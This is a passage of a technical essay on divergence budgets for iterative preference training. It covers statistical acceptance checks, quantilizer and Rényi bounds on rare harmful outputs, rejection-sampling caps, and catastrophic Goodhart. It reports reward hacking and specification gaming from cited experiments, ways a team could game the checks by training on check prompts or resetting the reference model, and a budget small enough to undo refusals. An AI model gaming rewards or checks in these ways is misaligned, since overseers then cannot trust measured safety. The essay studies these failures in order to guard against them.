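Choosing among many candidates has a similar effect. If ten models have the same true total, the lowest of their ten estimates will be about 1.5 standard errors too low on average. The team can train a new candidate to reduce its divergence, but it should use one set of samples to choose a candidate, η or checkpoint and a different set to check the resulting model. If it reuses the samples, the same errors that made the chosen model's estimate too low will also affect the check.

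The margin should also account for the number of checks. Suppose the team plans m checks and accepts a 5% chance of ever passing a model that is over the budget. Each check can then have an error rate of 5%/m. This Bonferroni correction remains valid when earlier results influence which model the team trains next, provided that every check uses new samples and its error rate is accurate.

| Planned checks | Error rate per check | Margin in standard errors | Highest passing estimate |
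|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 1% | 2.33 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 17.4 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 16.9 |

Round 4 in the ledger, at 17 nats, would pass with ten planned checks but fail with 50. Every measurement that could lead to acceptance counts as a check, including measurements of corrected candidates. A team that can't predict how many checks it will run can give its jth check an error rate of 5%/(j(j + 1)). These rates sum to no more than 5%, however long training continues. The margin is 1.96 standard errors for the first check and 3.32 for the tenth.

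Separate limits for medicine, coding and other domains don't require a further correction if a model must pass all of them. A model that truly exceeds one limit can be accepted only if it passes that check by luck, regardless of its results on the others.

These margins cover ordinary sampling error. They don't account for rare responses with extreme log-ratios that the samples missed.

Training on the check prompts can make the check misleading, even with a perfect estimator. Developers might add a KL penalty on those prompts, or the prompts might enter the preference data by accident. The model could then stay close to π0 on the check prompts while moving much farther from it on others. A person outside the training team should therefore hold the prompts and give the team only the results needed for the decision.

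A sealed second set of prompts can reveal the problem. Suppose the measured divergence is 12 nats on the regular prompts and 19 on the sealed ones, each with a standard error of 1. The difference of 7 nats is about five times its standard error of 1.4. If both sets came from the same mix of requests, chance is unlikely to produce a difference this large.

The team can keep one fixed set of prompts to track the trend across rounds, but it should use a new batch of prompts for each acceptance decision. If each check takes 100 prompts to reach the ledger's standard error of 1 nat, ten checks take 1,000 prompts.

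### When a new starting model is legitimate

A team could also pass the check by treating a later model as π0. In the idealized ledger, the round 5 model is 24 nats from the original π0 but only about 0.6 nats from π4. It clearly fails the check against π0, but it would pass easily if π4 became the new starting model. If later rounds continued in the same direction, a new budget of 20 nats with the same margin would let the model move about 70 nats from the original π0 before it failed again.

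Unlike refreshing the training anchor, changing the starting model for the budget restarts the count, so it should meet four conditions:

1. **The reason is independent of the budget.** Adopting a new pretrained model is a good reason. A failed check or a lack of remaining room isn't.
2. **The new model has earned the same trust.** People who didn't train it should test it at least as thoroughly as the original π0, including for problems that preference training may have introduced.
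3. **The team sets a new limit.** It should repeat the calibration for the new model.
4. **The old ledger stays open.** The team should keep the original π0 and, where the two models can score the same text, continue to report divergence from it.

A model trained from a new pretrained base on human-written demonstrations could meet these conditions. If the demonstrations came from π4 instead, supervised fine-tuning could copy π4's behavior into the new model. The team should then treat the new model as a continuation of the old series and keep the original π0 and budget.

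## What a total budget guarantees about rare harmful outputs

Even if the final model passes every check and really is within a budget of 5 nats, it may give some harmful response far more often than π0 did. How much more often depends on which divergence the budget limits. A limit on max divergence gives the strongest guarantee, and a quantilizer is the simplest example of such a limit.

### The quantilizer theorem

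Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring option. A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Developers could approximate a 0.1-quantilizer, with π0 as the trusted distribution, by drawing many responses from π0 and returning a random one from the best-scoring tenth.

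MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives her main result. The expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the trusted distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out a short proof. In its simplest form it has three steps:

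1. The quantilizer drops every output outside the top fraction q and divides the probabilities of the rest by q. Its probability for any output y, written Q(y), is therefore at most π0(y)/q.
2. Let c(y) be the cost of output y, which is never negative. Multiplying by it gives Q(y)·c(y) ≤ π0(y)·c(y)/q.
3. Adding this up over all outputs shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times π0's.

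The proof doesn't depend on the score, so the result holds even if the score is badly wrong. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the expected cost is the probability of a harmful response.

Step 1 limits max divergence, because log(Q(y)/π0(y)) never exceeds log(1/q). The limit is 2.30 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.61 nats for q = 0.01, and a limit of 5 nats corresponds to q ≈ 1/148. The other two steps work for any model that obeys such a limit, so a model with max divergence of at most B can raise any non-negative expected cost by a factor of at most e^B.

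No smaller factor would be valid without more information about how harmful each response is. If a model makes one response 1,000 times as likely, and only that response is harmful, the expected harm also becomes 1,000 times as large. The quantilizer has the highest expected score of all models with the same cap on the ratio.

The cost must not be negative, or hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in π0's average. For example, suppose π0's responses have a hidden value of +1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%, for an average of zero. A 0.1-quantilizer whose score favours the harmful tenth would average −9. Carey shows that quantilizers still have a guarantee if hidden benefits have a known upper limit. Without such a limit, only copying the trusted distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

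The guarantee also weakens when harm requires several decisions in a row. Suppose an agent can cause an accident only by taking ten unusual actions, each of which π0 takes 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each action separately could take each one 10% of the time, raising the chance of the accident from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, a factor of ten billion. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Increases in probability can compound across training rounds in the same way, since the rounds' max divergences add.

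Carey tested quantilizers in two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using people's recorded play as the trusted distribution. He trained networks to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores. Agents trained only to maximize the proxy reward exploited its flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with networks that imitated all the recordings, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in one control task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other and in pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. Carey points out that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer, so it may do worse than the guarantee.

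### Bounds for a response that π0 almost never gives

Let ε be the probability that π0 gives a harmful response and p the probability that πk does. The bounds come from sorting all responses into two groups, harmful and harmless. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that merging outcomes this way can't increase a Rényi divergence of any order, including KL and max divergence. So if the full models are within B nats of each other, the two-outcome versions are too.

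For KL, this means that

p · log(p/ε) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ B

The left side is at least p · log(1/ε) − log 2, because the uncertainty in a two-way choice never exceeds log 2. Rearranging gives

p ≤ (B + log 2) / log(1/ε)

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the log of the average ratio πk(y)/π0(y) over πk's responses. For this divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives p ≤ √(ε · e^B). For max divergence, the quantilizer argument gives p ≤ ε · e^B.

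The table applies these formulas to a harmful response that π0 gives once in a million responses. In 10 million responses, π0 would give it about ten times.

| Divergence limited to 5 nats | Highest possible p | Harmful responses in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.41 | 4.1 million |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.012 | 122,000 |
| Max | 0.00015 | 1,480 |

A model can actually reach the KL figure. One that gives the harmful response 41% of the time, and otherwise answers exactly as π0 does when π0's response is harmless, is 5 nats from π0.

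The rows compare guarantees rather than policies, because a model's divergence depends on which measure is used. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) notes that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so KL is the lowest of the three and max divergence the highest. The model that gives the harmful response 41% of the time has a KL divergence of 5.0 nats, an order-2 divergence of 12.0 and a max divergence of 12.9. It would pass the KL budget but fail the other two.

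For best-of-n sampling, the three values are much closer together. A table of bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives about 4.0 nats of KL for best-of-148, 4.3 nats at order 2 and 5.0 nats of max divergence. From the KL alone, a developer could conclude only that the harmful response has a probability of at most 34%, whereas the max divergence lowers that bound to 0.015%.

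None of the three budgets constrains this response at 50 nats, a level that Wolf and colleagues' models passed in their experiments. Each budget stops constraining a response at log(1/ε), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million response. All three divergences equal exactly log(1/ε) for a model that gives only harmful responses, in the same proportions as π0. A budget of 50 nats rules out such a model only if π0 gives harmful responses less than once in about 5 × 10²¹ attempts.

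Developers can also work backwards from the harm they are willing to accept. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million response stays below 1%, they would need a limit of 0.08 nats on KL, 4.6 on order-2 divergence or 9.2 on max divergence. The KL limit is far too tight for most preference training. (At such small budgets, developers should solve the two-outcome inequality exactly, because the simpler formula never gives a value below 5% for this response.)

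Common behaviours need even less KL to change. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the two-outcome inequality to study how far a vendor's training restricts a model's recommendations. If a model chooses its default option 90% of the time, lowering that to 50% takes at least 0.51 nats. The minimum is 1.61 nats when starting from 99% and 2.76 when starting from 99.9%. Each further tenfold reduction in how often the model departs from its default raises the minimum by only about 1.15 nats. If the default is to refuse dangerous requests, a budget of 5 nats is more than enough to allow training to undo it.

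A budget on KL averaged over prompts is weaker still, because a small group of dangerous prompts can account for most of the divergence.

### How training could reach the worst case

The KL bound describes the worst model that the budget allows. Most training wouldn't produce that model, because nothing would specifically reward one particular harmful response. But an error in the reward model can give such a response a high reward.

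Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the one-in-a-million harmful response one extra unit of reward and rates all other responses equally. The exact KL-penalized solution multiplies the harmful response's probability by exp(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. The table shows the result for three values of the penalty strength β.

| β | Probability of the harmful response | Total KL |
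|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.074 | 42% | 5.2 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.074 makes the harmful response about 20 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the model is well within a budget of 5 nats but already gives the harmful response more than 20,000 times as often as π0. At β = 0.2, it gives that response about 150 times as often, and the KL is too small to distinguish from zero in an ordinary sample.

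The same thing happens when developers refresh the anchor and keep the same reward model. Two exact rounds at β = 0.2 produce the model in the second row. A third round would raise the effective reward advantage to 15 nats and the probability to about 77%.

### Bounds on average scores

KL gives a more useful guarantee about scores that don't depend on rare events. For a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to √(KL/2). A KL of 0.02 nats limits the change to 0.1, and a KL of 0.5 nats limits it to 0.5. At 2 nats the limit is uninformative because it reaches 1, the full range of the score.

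*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version of this bound, √(2·KL), to explain why models forget earlier skills during fine-tuning. For scores between 0 and 1, this is twice as large as it needs to be, because the paper bounds the change in score by twice the total variation distance when the distance itself is enough. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two models give to any set of responses.

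The inequality can also be used in reverse, since a drop in a test score implies that the model has moved by at least a certain KL. In Khan and colleagues' results, supervised fine-tuning on one task lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 66.9% to 42.3%. If both scores reflect ordinary sampling, the average KL on those questions must be at least 0.12 nats. A small KL on the training task doesn't guarantee that other scores are safe, because the theorem needs the KL on the prompts used for the test. Khan and colleagues compared forgetting with KL on prompts from the new task instead.

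Pinsker's inequality is a poor choice for bounding rare harm because it doesn't account for how rare the harm was under π0. With a total budget of 0.08 nats, it allows the probability of any response to rise by up to 20 percentage points. The two-outcome inequality shows that if a response had a one-in-a-million probability under π0, its probability can't rise above 1%.

#### Rewards without a fixed range

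Reward models usually have no highest or lowest possible score, so Pinsker's inequality doesn't apply to them directly. Mroueh proves a bound for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under π0, which means that extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ:

gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

With σ = 1, the reward can rise by at most 3.2 units on a budget of 5 nats and 10 units on a budget of 50 nats. The bound is exact in the earlier example with normally distributed rewards. For a given budget, it depends only on the reward's distribution under π0, so a better training method can't exceed it. Larger gains are possible if extreme rewards are more common than assumed.

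Developers can't simply use the measured standard deviation as σ. If the cost is 1 for one in a million of π0's responses and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is 0.001. Using that as σ would limit the average cost at 5 nats to about 0.003, but the average can actually reach 0.41. To cover a cost this rare, σ has to be about 0.19, which gives a bound of 0.60. Developers can't tell that σ must be this large from a sample that contains no harmful responses.

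Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound with an exact formula for the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective:

gain in average reward = β · [KL(π‖π0) + KL(π0‖π)]

They present this as disproving the view that reward grows with the square root of KL. But the upper bound still holds under its assumption, and the two formulas agree exactly in the normal case. After one round at β = 1, both KLs are 0.5 nats and the gain is 1.

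Another of their formulas predicts how training on one reward will change the average of any other score. The change equals the covariance, over π0's responses, between that score and the ratio of exp(r/β) to its average. Developers could use this to estimate the rise in a harm score before training. This could work for common problems such as rudeness. But a sample of 10,000 responses has only a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million harmful response, so the estimate would almost always miss the rise in that harm.

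### What samples can establish

Developers can estimate KL reasonably well from samples, but a limit on KL only weakly limits rare harmful outputs. Limiting max divergence, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes as the worst-case counterpart of KL, would control these outputs well, but developers can't confirm from samples that such a limit holds.

Samples can still support a weaker version of the guarantee. Let δ be the probability that a response from πk has a log-ratio above some threshold T. Then

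p ≤ ε · e^T + δ

To see why, we can divide the harmful responses into two groups. Those with log-ratios of at most T are at most e^T times as likely as under π0, so their total probability is at most ε · e^T. The others have a total probability of at most δ.

If log-ratios are normally distributed and the KL is 2 nats, about 0.13% of responses have log-ratios above 8. With T = 8, the probability of a one-in-a-million harmful response is then at most 0.43%, compared with about 18% under the KL limit alone. A sample of 10,000 responses would include about 14 with log-ratios above 8, enough for a rough estimate of δ. It is therefore worth recording the share of responses above a few thresholds alongside the average, as long as the team chooses the thresholds before sampling.

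The log-ratio check covers every kind of harm that π0 rarely produced, including kinds nobody has thought to test for, whereas a direct safety test works only if the judge recognizes the harm. But the log-ratio check can't show that a harm is rarer than the sample can detect. Even if none of 30,000 responses exceeds the threshold, δ could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The check is also useless for a model 50 nats from π0, because typical log-ratios are then around 50, and e^50 is far too large a factor to usefully limit rare harms.

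### Chi-squared penalties

Some researchers propose changing the penalty so that training itself avoids large ratios. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence is the average of πk(y)/π0(y) over πk's responses, minus 1. It equals e^D2 − 1, where D2 is the order-2 Rényi divergence, so a limit on χ² gives the order-2 guarantee. An order-2 limit of 5 nats equals a χ² limit of about 147.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for this penalty because it connects the proxy reward to the true one. They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, under the original policy. For single responses, with all gains in standard deviations under π0, their argument gives

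true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 3 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the true reward must have risen by at least 1.4 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. Unlike Mroueh's bound, this one uses the ordinary standard deviation. However, it applies to average quality, which can rise while some rare harm also increases.

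The χ² penalty also responds differently to errors in the reward model. The ideal model's ratio to π0 grows exponentially with reward under a KL penalty, but linearly under a χ² penalty, by 1/(2β) for each extra unit of reward. In the earlier example, where the reward model gave a harmful response one extra unit of reward, a KL penalty with β = 0.074 raised the response's probability from one in a million to 42%. A χ² penalty with the same coefficient would raise it to about eight in a million. The coefficients aren't directly comparable, but the χ² coefficient would have to be about 10⁻⁶ for a similar increase.

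If rewards lie within a range R, the exactly optimal policy never makes an output more than 1 + R/(2β) times as likely as it is under π0. With R = 1 and β = 0.074, one round could multiply the probability of any harmful output by at most 7.8. This restores the max-divergence guarantee, at least in theory. Resetting the reference model to the latest policy each round would allow another factor of 7.8 every time, so the penalty should always be measured against π0.

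A trained network may not reach the exact optimum, and the team can't confirm the result by estimating χ² from samples afterwards. Suppose πk gives some response once in 10,000 attempts, while π0 gives it once in a trillion. That response adds only about 0.002 nats to the KL, but it adds 10,000 to χ². A sample of 5,000 responses from πk has a 61% chance of missing it. A χ² penalty can therefore make extreme ratios less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model has none.

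### Capping the ratio when answering users

Developers can make the guarantee certain by building the limit into the system that answers users. The simplest way is to generate every candidate response with π0. If the system draws n responses from π0 and returns one, it can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n is harmful, which has probability at most nε. For best-of-148 and a one-in-a-million harm, this is at most 148 in a million.

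This holds for any method of choosing among the candidates, however flawed the reward model is. Developers can use the latest reward model for the choice, or use πk itself through rejection sampling:

1. Draw a response y from π0.
2. Accept it with probability πk(y)/(M · π0(y)), or always accept it if that number is above 1.
3. After a rejection, draw again. If none of n candidates passes, return the last one.

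Accepted responses follow πk's distribution, except that those more than M times as likely under πk as under π0 appear less often than they should, because M caps this ratio. The limit on the number of draws ensures that no response is more than n times as likely as it is under π0.

The guarantee only slightly reduces the best possible reward. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL limit of 5 nats allows an average gain of up to 3.2. A quantilizer with q = 1/148, which has a max divergence of 5 nats, gains 2.8, and best-of-148 gains about 2.6. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward theoretically possible at its KL on both a safety task and a summarization task, while models trained with PPO and GRPO fell well short.

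The main drawback is the amount of computation. In the normal case, rejection sampling with M = 148 needs about 153 drafts per answer to reproduce a model 2 nats from π0. For a model 50 nats away, it would need about 24 million. Training a network to imitate the sampler would avoid the repeated drafts, but the guarantee would not apply to that network.

A cheaper method starts with a draft from the trained model:

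1. Draw a response y from πk.
2. Keep it with probability M · π0(y)/πk(y), or always keep it if that number is above 1.
3. After a rejection, answer with a fresh response from π0.

The system returns y through a kept draft with probability at most M · π0(y), and through the fallback with probability at most π0(y), so no response is more than M + 1 times as likely as under π0. With M = 147, the system's max divergence from π0 is at most 5 nats, even if nobody has measured πk's own max divergence.

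This method usually needs only one or two drafts, but it relies on accurate probabilities. If the inference engine produces a response ten times as often as the scoring software calculates, the limit for that response can be ten times too low. Drawing every candidate from π0 avoids this problem because the limit then depends only on the number of draws.

The fallback also discards much of the training if πk has moved far from π0. The table shows this for M = 147 in the normal case.

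| KL of πk from π0 | Drafts kept | Reward gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 62% | 50% |
| 12.5 | 10% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.0006% | 0.0003% |

A total KL budget can therefore help the sampler by keeping πk close enough to π0 that most drafts pass. At 2 nats, users get nearly all the benefit of training and a firm limit on rare harm, but at 50 nats they would almost always get π0's answer. Harmless changes in wording also count toward the allowed ratio, so a long response could fail the check just because πk tends to write in a different style. This may be the biggest practical obstacle to a strict cap for models that write hundreds of tokens at a time.

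## Faults in the reward and the starting model that a budget does not cover

A divergence budget limits how far training can move a model, but it does not ensure that the movement improves the model. A model can exploit some reward errors while staying far below any practical limit on divergence. The budget also limits how much training can repair any faults in the starting model, π0.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

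*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from π0. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme values are more common than in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal.

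Their construction has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let F(t) be the probability that a response from π0 has a proxy reward above t.
2. Raise the total probability of those responses to c/t, for some constant c, without changing their relative proportions. Scale all other responses down slightly.
3. Each of the favoured responses scores more than t, so together they raise the average reward by about c or more.

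The KL is roughly (c/t) · log(c/(t · F(t))). With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, but the gain does not. Raising the probability to slightly more than c/t makes the gain grow without limit. In the table, π0 exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, and the new model does so with probability 1/t^0.8. The last column gives the largest possible gain at the same KL if rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1.

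| t | Chance under π0 | Chance under the new model | KL | Proxy gain | Largest gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 0.001 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1,500 | 0.00001 |

In the first row, the new model behaves like π0 in all but one of 10,000 responses. If true quality is light-tailed, a divergence this small can hardly change its average, even though the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

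Training may never find such a model. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary penalized training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, which is what a budget imposes. Once a model reaches the cap, training can still raise the proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added KL by undoing real improvements elsewhere. They expect quality to end up near π0's level, but they support this with an informal model, not a proof.

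The two reward models they tested, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion, looked light-tailed. Starling's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's rewards for random sequences of tokens. Starling's rewards for 30,000 random sequences were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A model that used the highest-scoring one they found in 1% of its responses would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 units of reward.

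This is reassuring about ordinary responses, but samples of this size can't rule out a heavy tail further out. Even the first row of the table depends on responses that π0 gives once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that quality will keep improving as the penalty is weakened. Kwa and colleagues prove that it improves without limit if quality has no upper bound and the error is both light-tailed and independent of quality, but they acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent. In one of their examples, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except on mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Among responses with a proxy reward above 6, mediocre ones with large positive errors outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. As the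 required proxy reward rises, average quality levels off at 1, although the paper gives the limit as 0. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold rewards fall.

Developers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, provided that the extreme rewards aren't real. In trading, very large gains and losses are real, and a cap would remove the agent's incentive to pursue or avoid them. Capping the ratio to π0 when the model answers users would also work, because the case in the first row of the table requires some responses to become 10¹¹ times as likely.

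### Simple behaviour that π0 has not ruled out

Developers trust π0 partly because it imitates people they trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can stay close to π0 while moving very far from those people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but π0 gives it a 1% chance because the training data didn't rule it out. π0 is an excellent imitation by the usual standard, since KL(people ‖ π0) is 0.01 nats. A new model that always takes the action has a KL of 4.6 nats from π0 but an infinite KL from the people.

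Their main theorem explains why an imitator would give such actions a meaningful probability. It concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that explains the demonstrators' behaviour. Write a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and pursues near-maximal reward after it.
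2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant is only slightly longer. With 20 extra bits, its initial weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's, or about one in a million.
3. The training data can't lower that share, because the two programs have made the same predictions so far.
4. After the event, the predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least a millionth of its probability. A model that switches to this behaviour completely is at most 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats, from the predictor.

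The 13.9 nats cover the whole remaining episode, however long it is. More training data helps only by increasing the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real network is an ideal predictor, and the theorem assumes that the agent can find a near-optimal policy. The result is worrying only when near-maximal reward is bad, for example because the agent can get it by taking control of how people measure the reward.

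Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with a hard limit on total KL. They first tried a per-token penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. They then designed a network whose total KL over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit.

The agent played a teacher, and the Mixtral 8x7B base model played the student. The reward was a small sentiment model's score for how positive the student's replies were. Over a 256-token conversation, the teacher could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats.

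The teachers learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the KL. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added little KL. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the KL per token was lower.

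GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7%. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn a behaviour that Mixtral shows in one of 22,000 conversations into one that occurs in every conversation. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's worries with repeated silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teachers had diverged by more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict.

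The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. It also used only a few training runs and a base model without supervised fine-tuning. A π0 trained on examples of good teaching would probably assign silence a lower probability, so the switch would require more KL.

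The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns. If three explanations give a dangerous command probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2%, the imitator gives it 0%. If they give a routine command 60%, 65% and 70%, the imitator gives it 60%. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

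If the set includes the true explanation, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators would. A model's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare over time, but they had no practical way to compute the imitator for a language model. They also show that replacing KL with total variation distance would be worse. Even if π0 were a perfect copy of the demonstrators, a model optimized under a limit on that distance would raise the probability only of actions that maximize the faulty reward.

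### Small changes that lead an agent into new situations

In the teaching experiment, each silence changed the conversation in a way that made the next one more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether penalizing changes in the situations an agent reaches works better than penalizing changes in its actions. They used five environments in which the proxy reward omits or misjudges something important:

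- **Traffic:** Self-driving cars maximize average speed, when the aim is to shorten everyone's journey.
- **Pandemic:** A policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy ignores part of their political cost.
- **Glucose:** A controller gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of their health.
- **RLHF:** A small reward model stands in for a larger one.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a grid, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

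Without a penalty, every agent ended up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. For example, the cars blocked motorway on-ramps so that the remaining traffic could go faster. The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
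|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² over actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL over states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² over states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
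| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The glucose results are the strongest evidence for considering the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions brought no improvement, while penalties on states and actions closed most of the gap between the starting policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

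The choice between KL and χ² mattered less. In the RLHF test, χ² finished 0.13 ahead, but the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. Penalizing states alone with KL produced the best pandemic score of any penalty (−10.24), but doing so with χ² barely improved on the starting policy in traffic (−2.18).

These penalties also had an advantage because the researchers chose the best strengths using the true reward, which developers usually don't have. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the whole response counts as one action, so the distinction between actions and situations disappears. For an agent that uses tools over many turns, the results support adding limits on consequential situations to a total KL budget.

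### One reward for users who disagree

A reward model that fits a single score to people with different preferences can mislead training, even with unlimited comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss with a ratio they call distortion. It is the best average utility that any model within the KL budget could give users, divided by the average utility of the trained model.

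Their proof uses three responses and a budget of log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the numerical version below, users choose between responses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with utilities multiplied by 5, so they pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

| Response | Utility for 95% of users | Utility for 5% of users | Average utility | How often it beats C | Probability under π0 |
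|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.2% | About 50% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.6% | About 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – | 10⁻³⁰ |

Suppose C is so common in the comparison data that A and B are nearly always paired with C and rarely with each other. B beats C more often than A does, because the minority almost always prefers B to C. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A would win 69% of direct comparisons with B.

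C has the highest reward, but a model that always gave it would be 69 nats from π0. Training instead moves nearly all the probability from A to B, which the budget of 0.69 nats is just enough to allow. Average utility falls from 0.12 under π0 to 0.05. Using the same budget to favor A would have raised it to 0.19, nearly four times the utility that training reaches. In the general proof, this ratio can grow exponentially as users' choices become more consistent.

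The example depends on a large mismatch between the comparison data and π0. If π0 writes both responses in every pair, the mismatch can't arise in the first round. It could arise later if a team reuses comparisons from other models or if the current model has moved far from π0. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the comparison data match π0.

They also show that a different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids the exponential loss. It searches for a model that wins at least half of its direct comparisons against any other model within the same KL budget. In the example, it would choose A over B. When choices are as consistent as these, it always achieves at least about 40% of the best average utility available within the budget. Both methods have the same budget, so the improvement comes entirely from how training uses the preferences.

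### When the model shapes its next reward model

Collecting new preferences in each round gives developers a chance to correct the reward model, but the judges see only the kinds of response that the current model writes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can create a loop in which the reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes it more common, and the next reward model learns mostly from these responses. Retraining can then reinforce the error instead of correcting it, a result they call alignment collapse.

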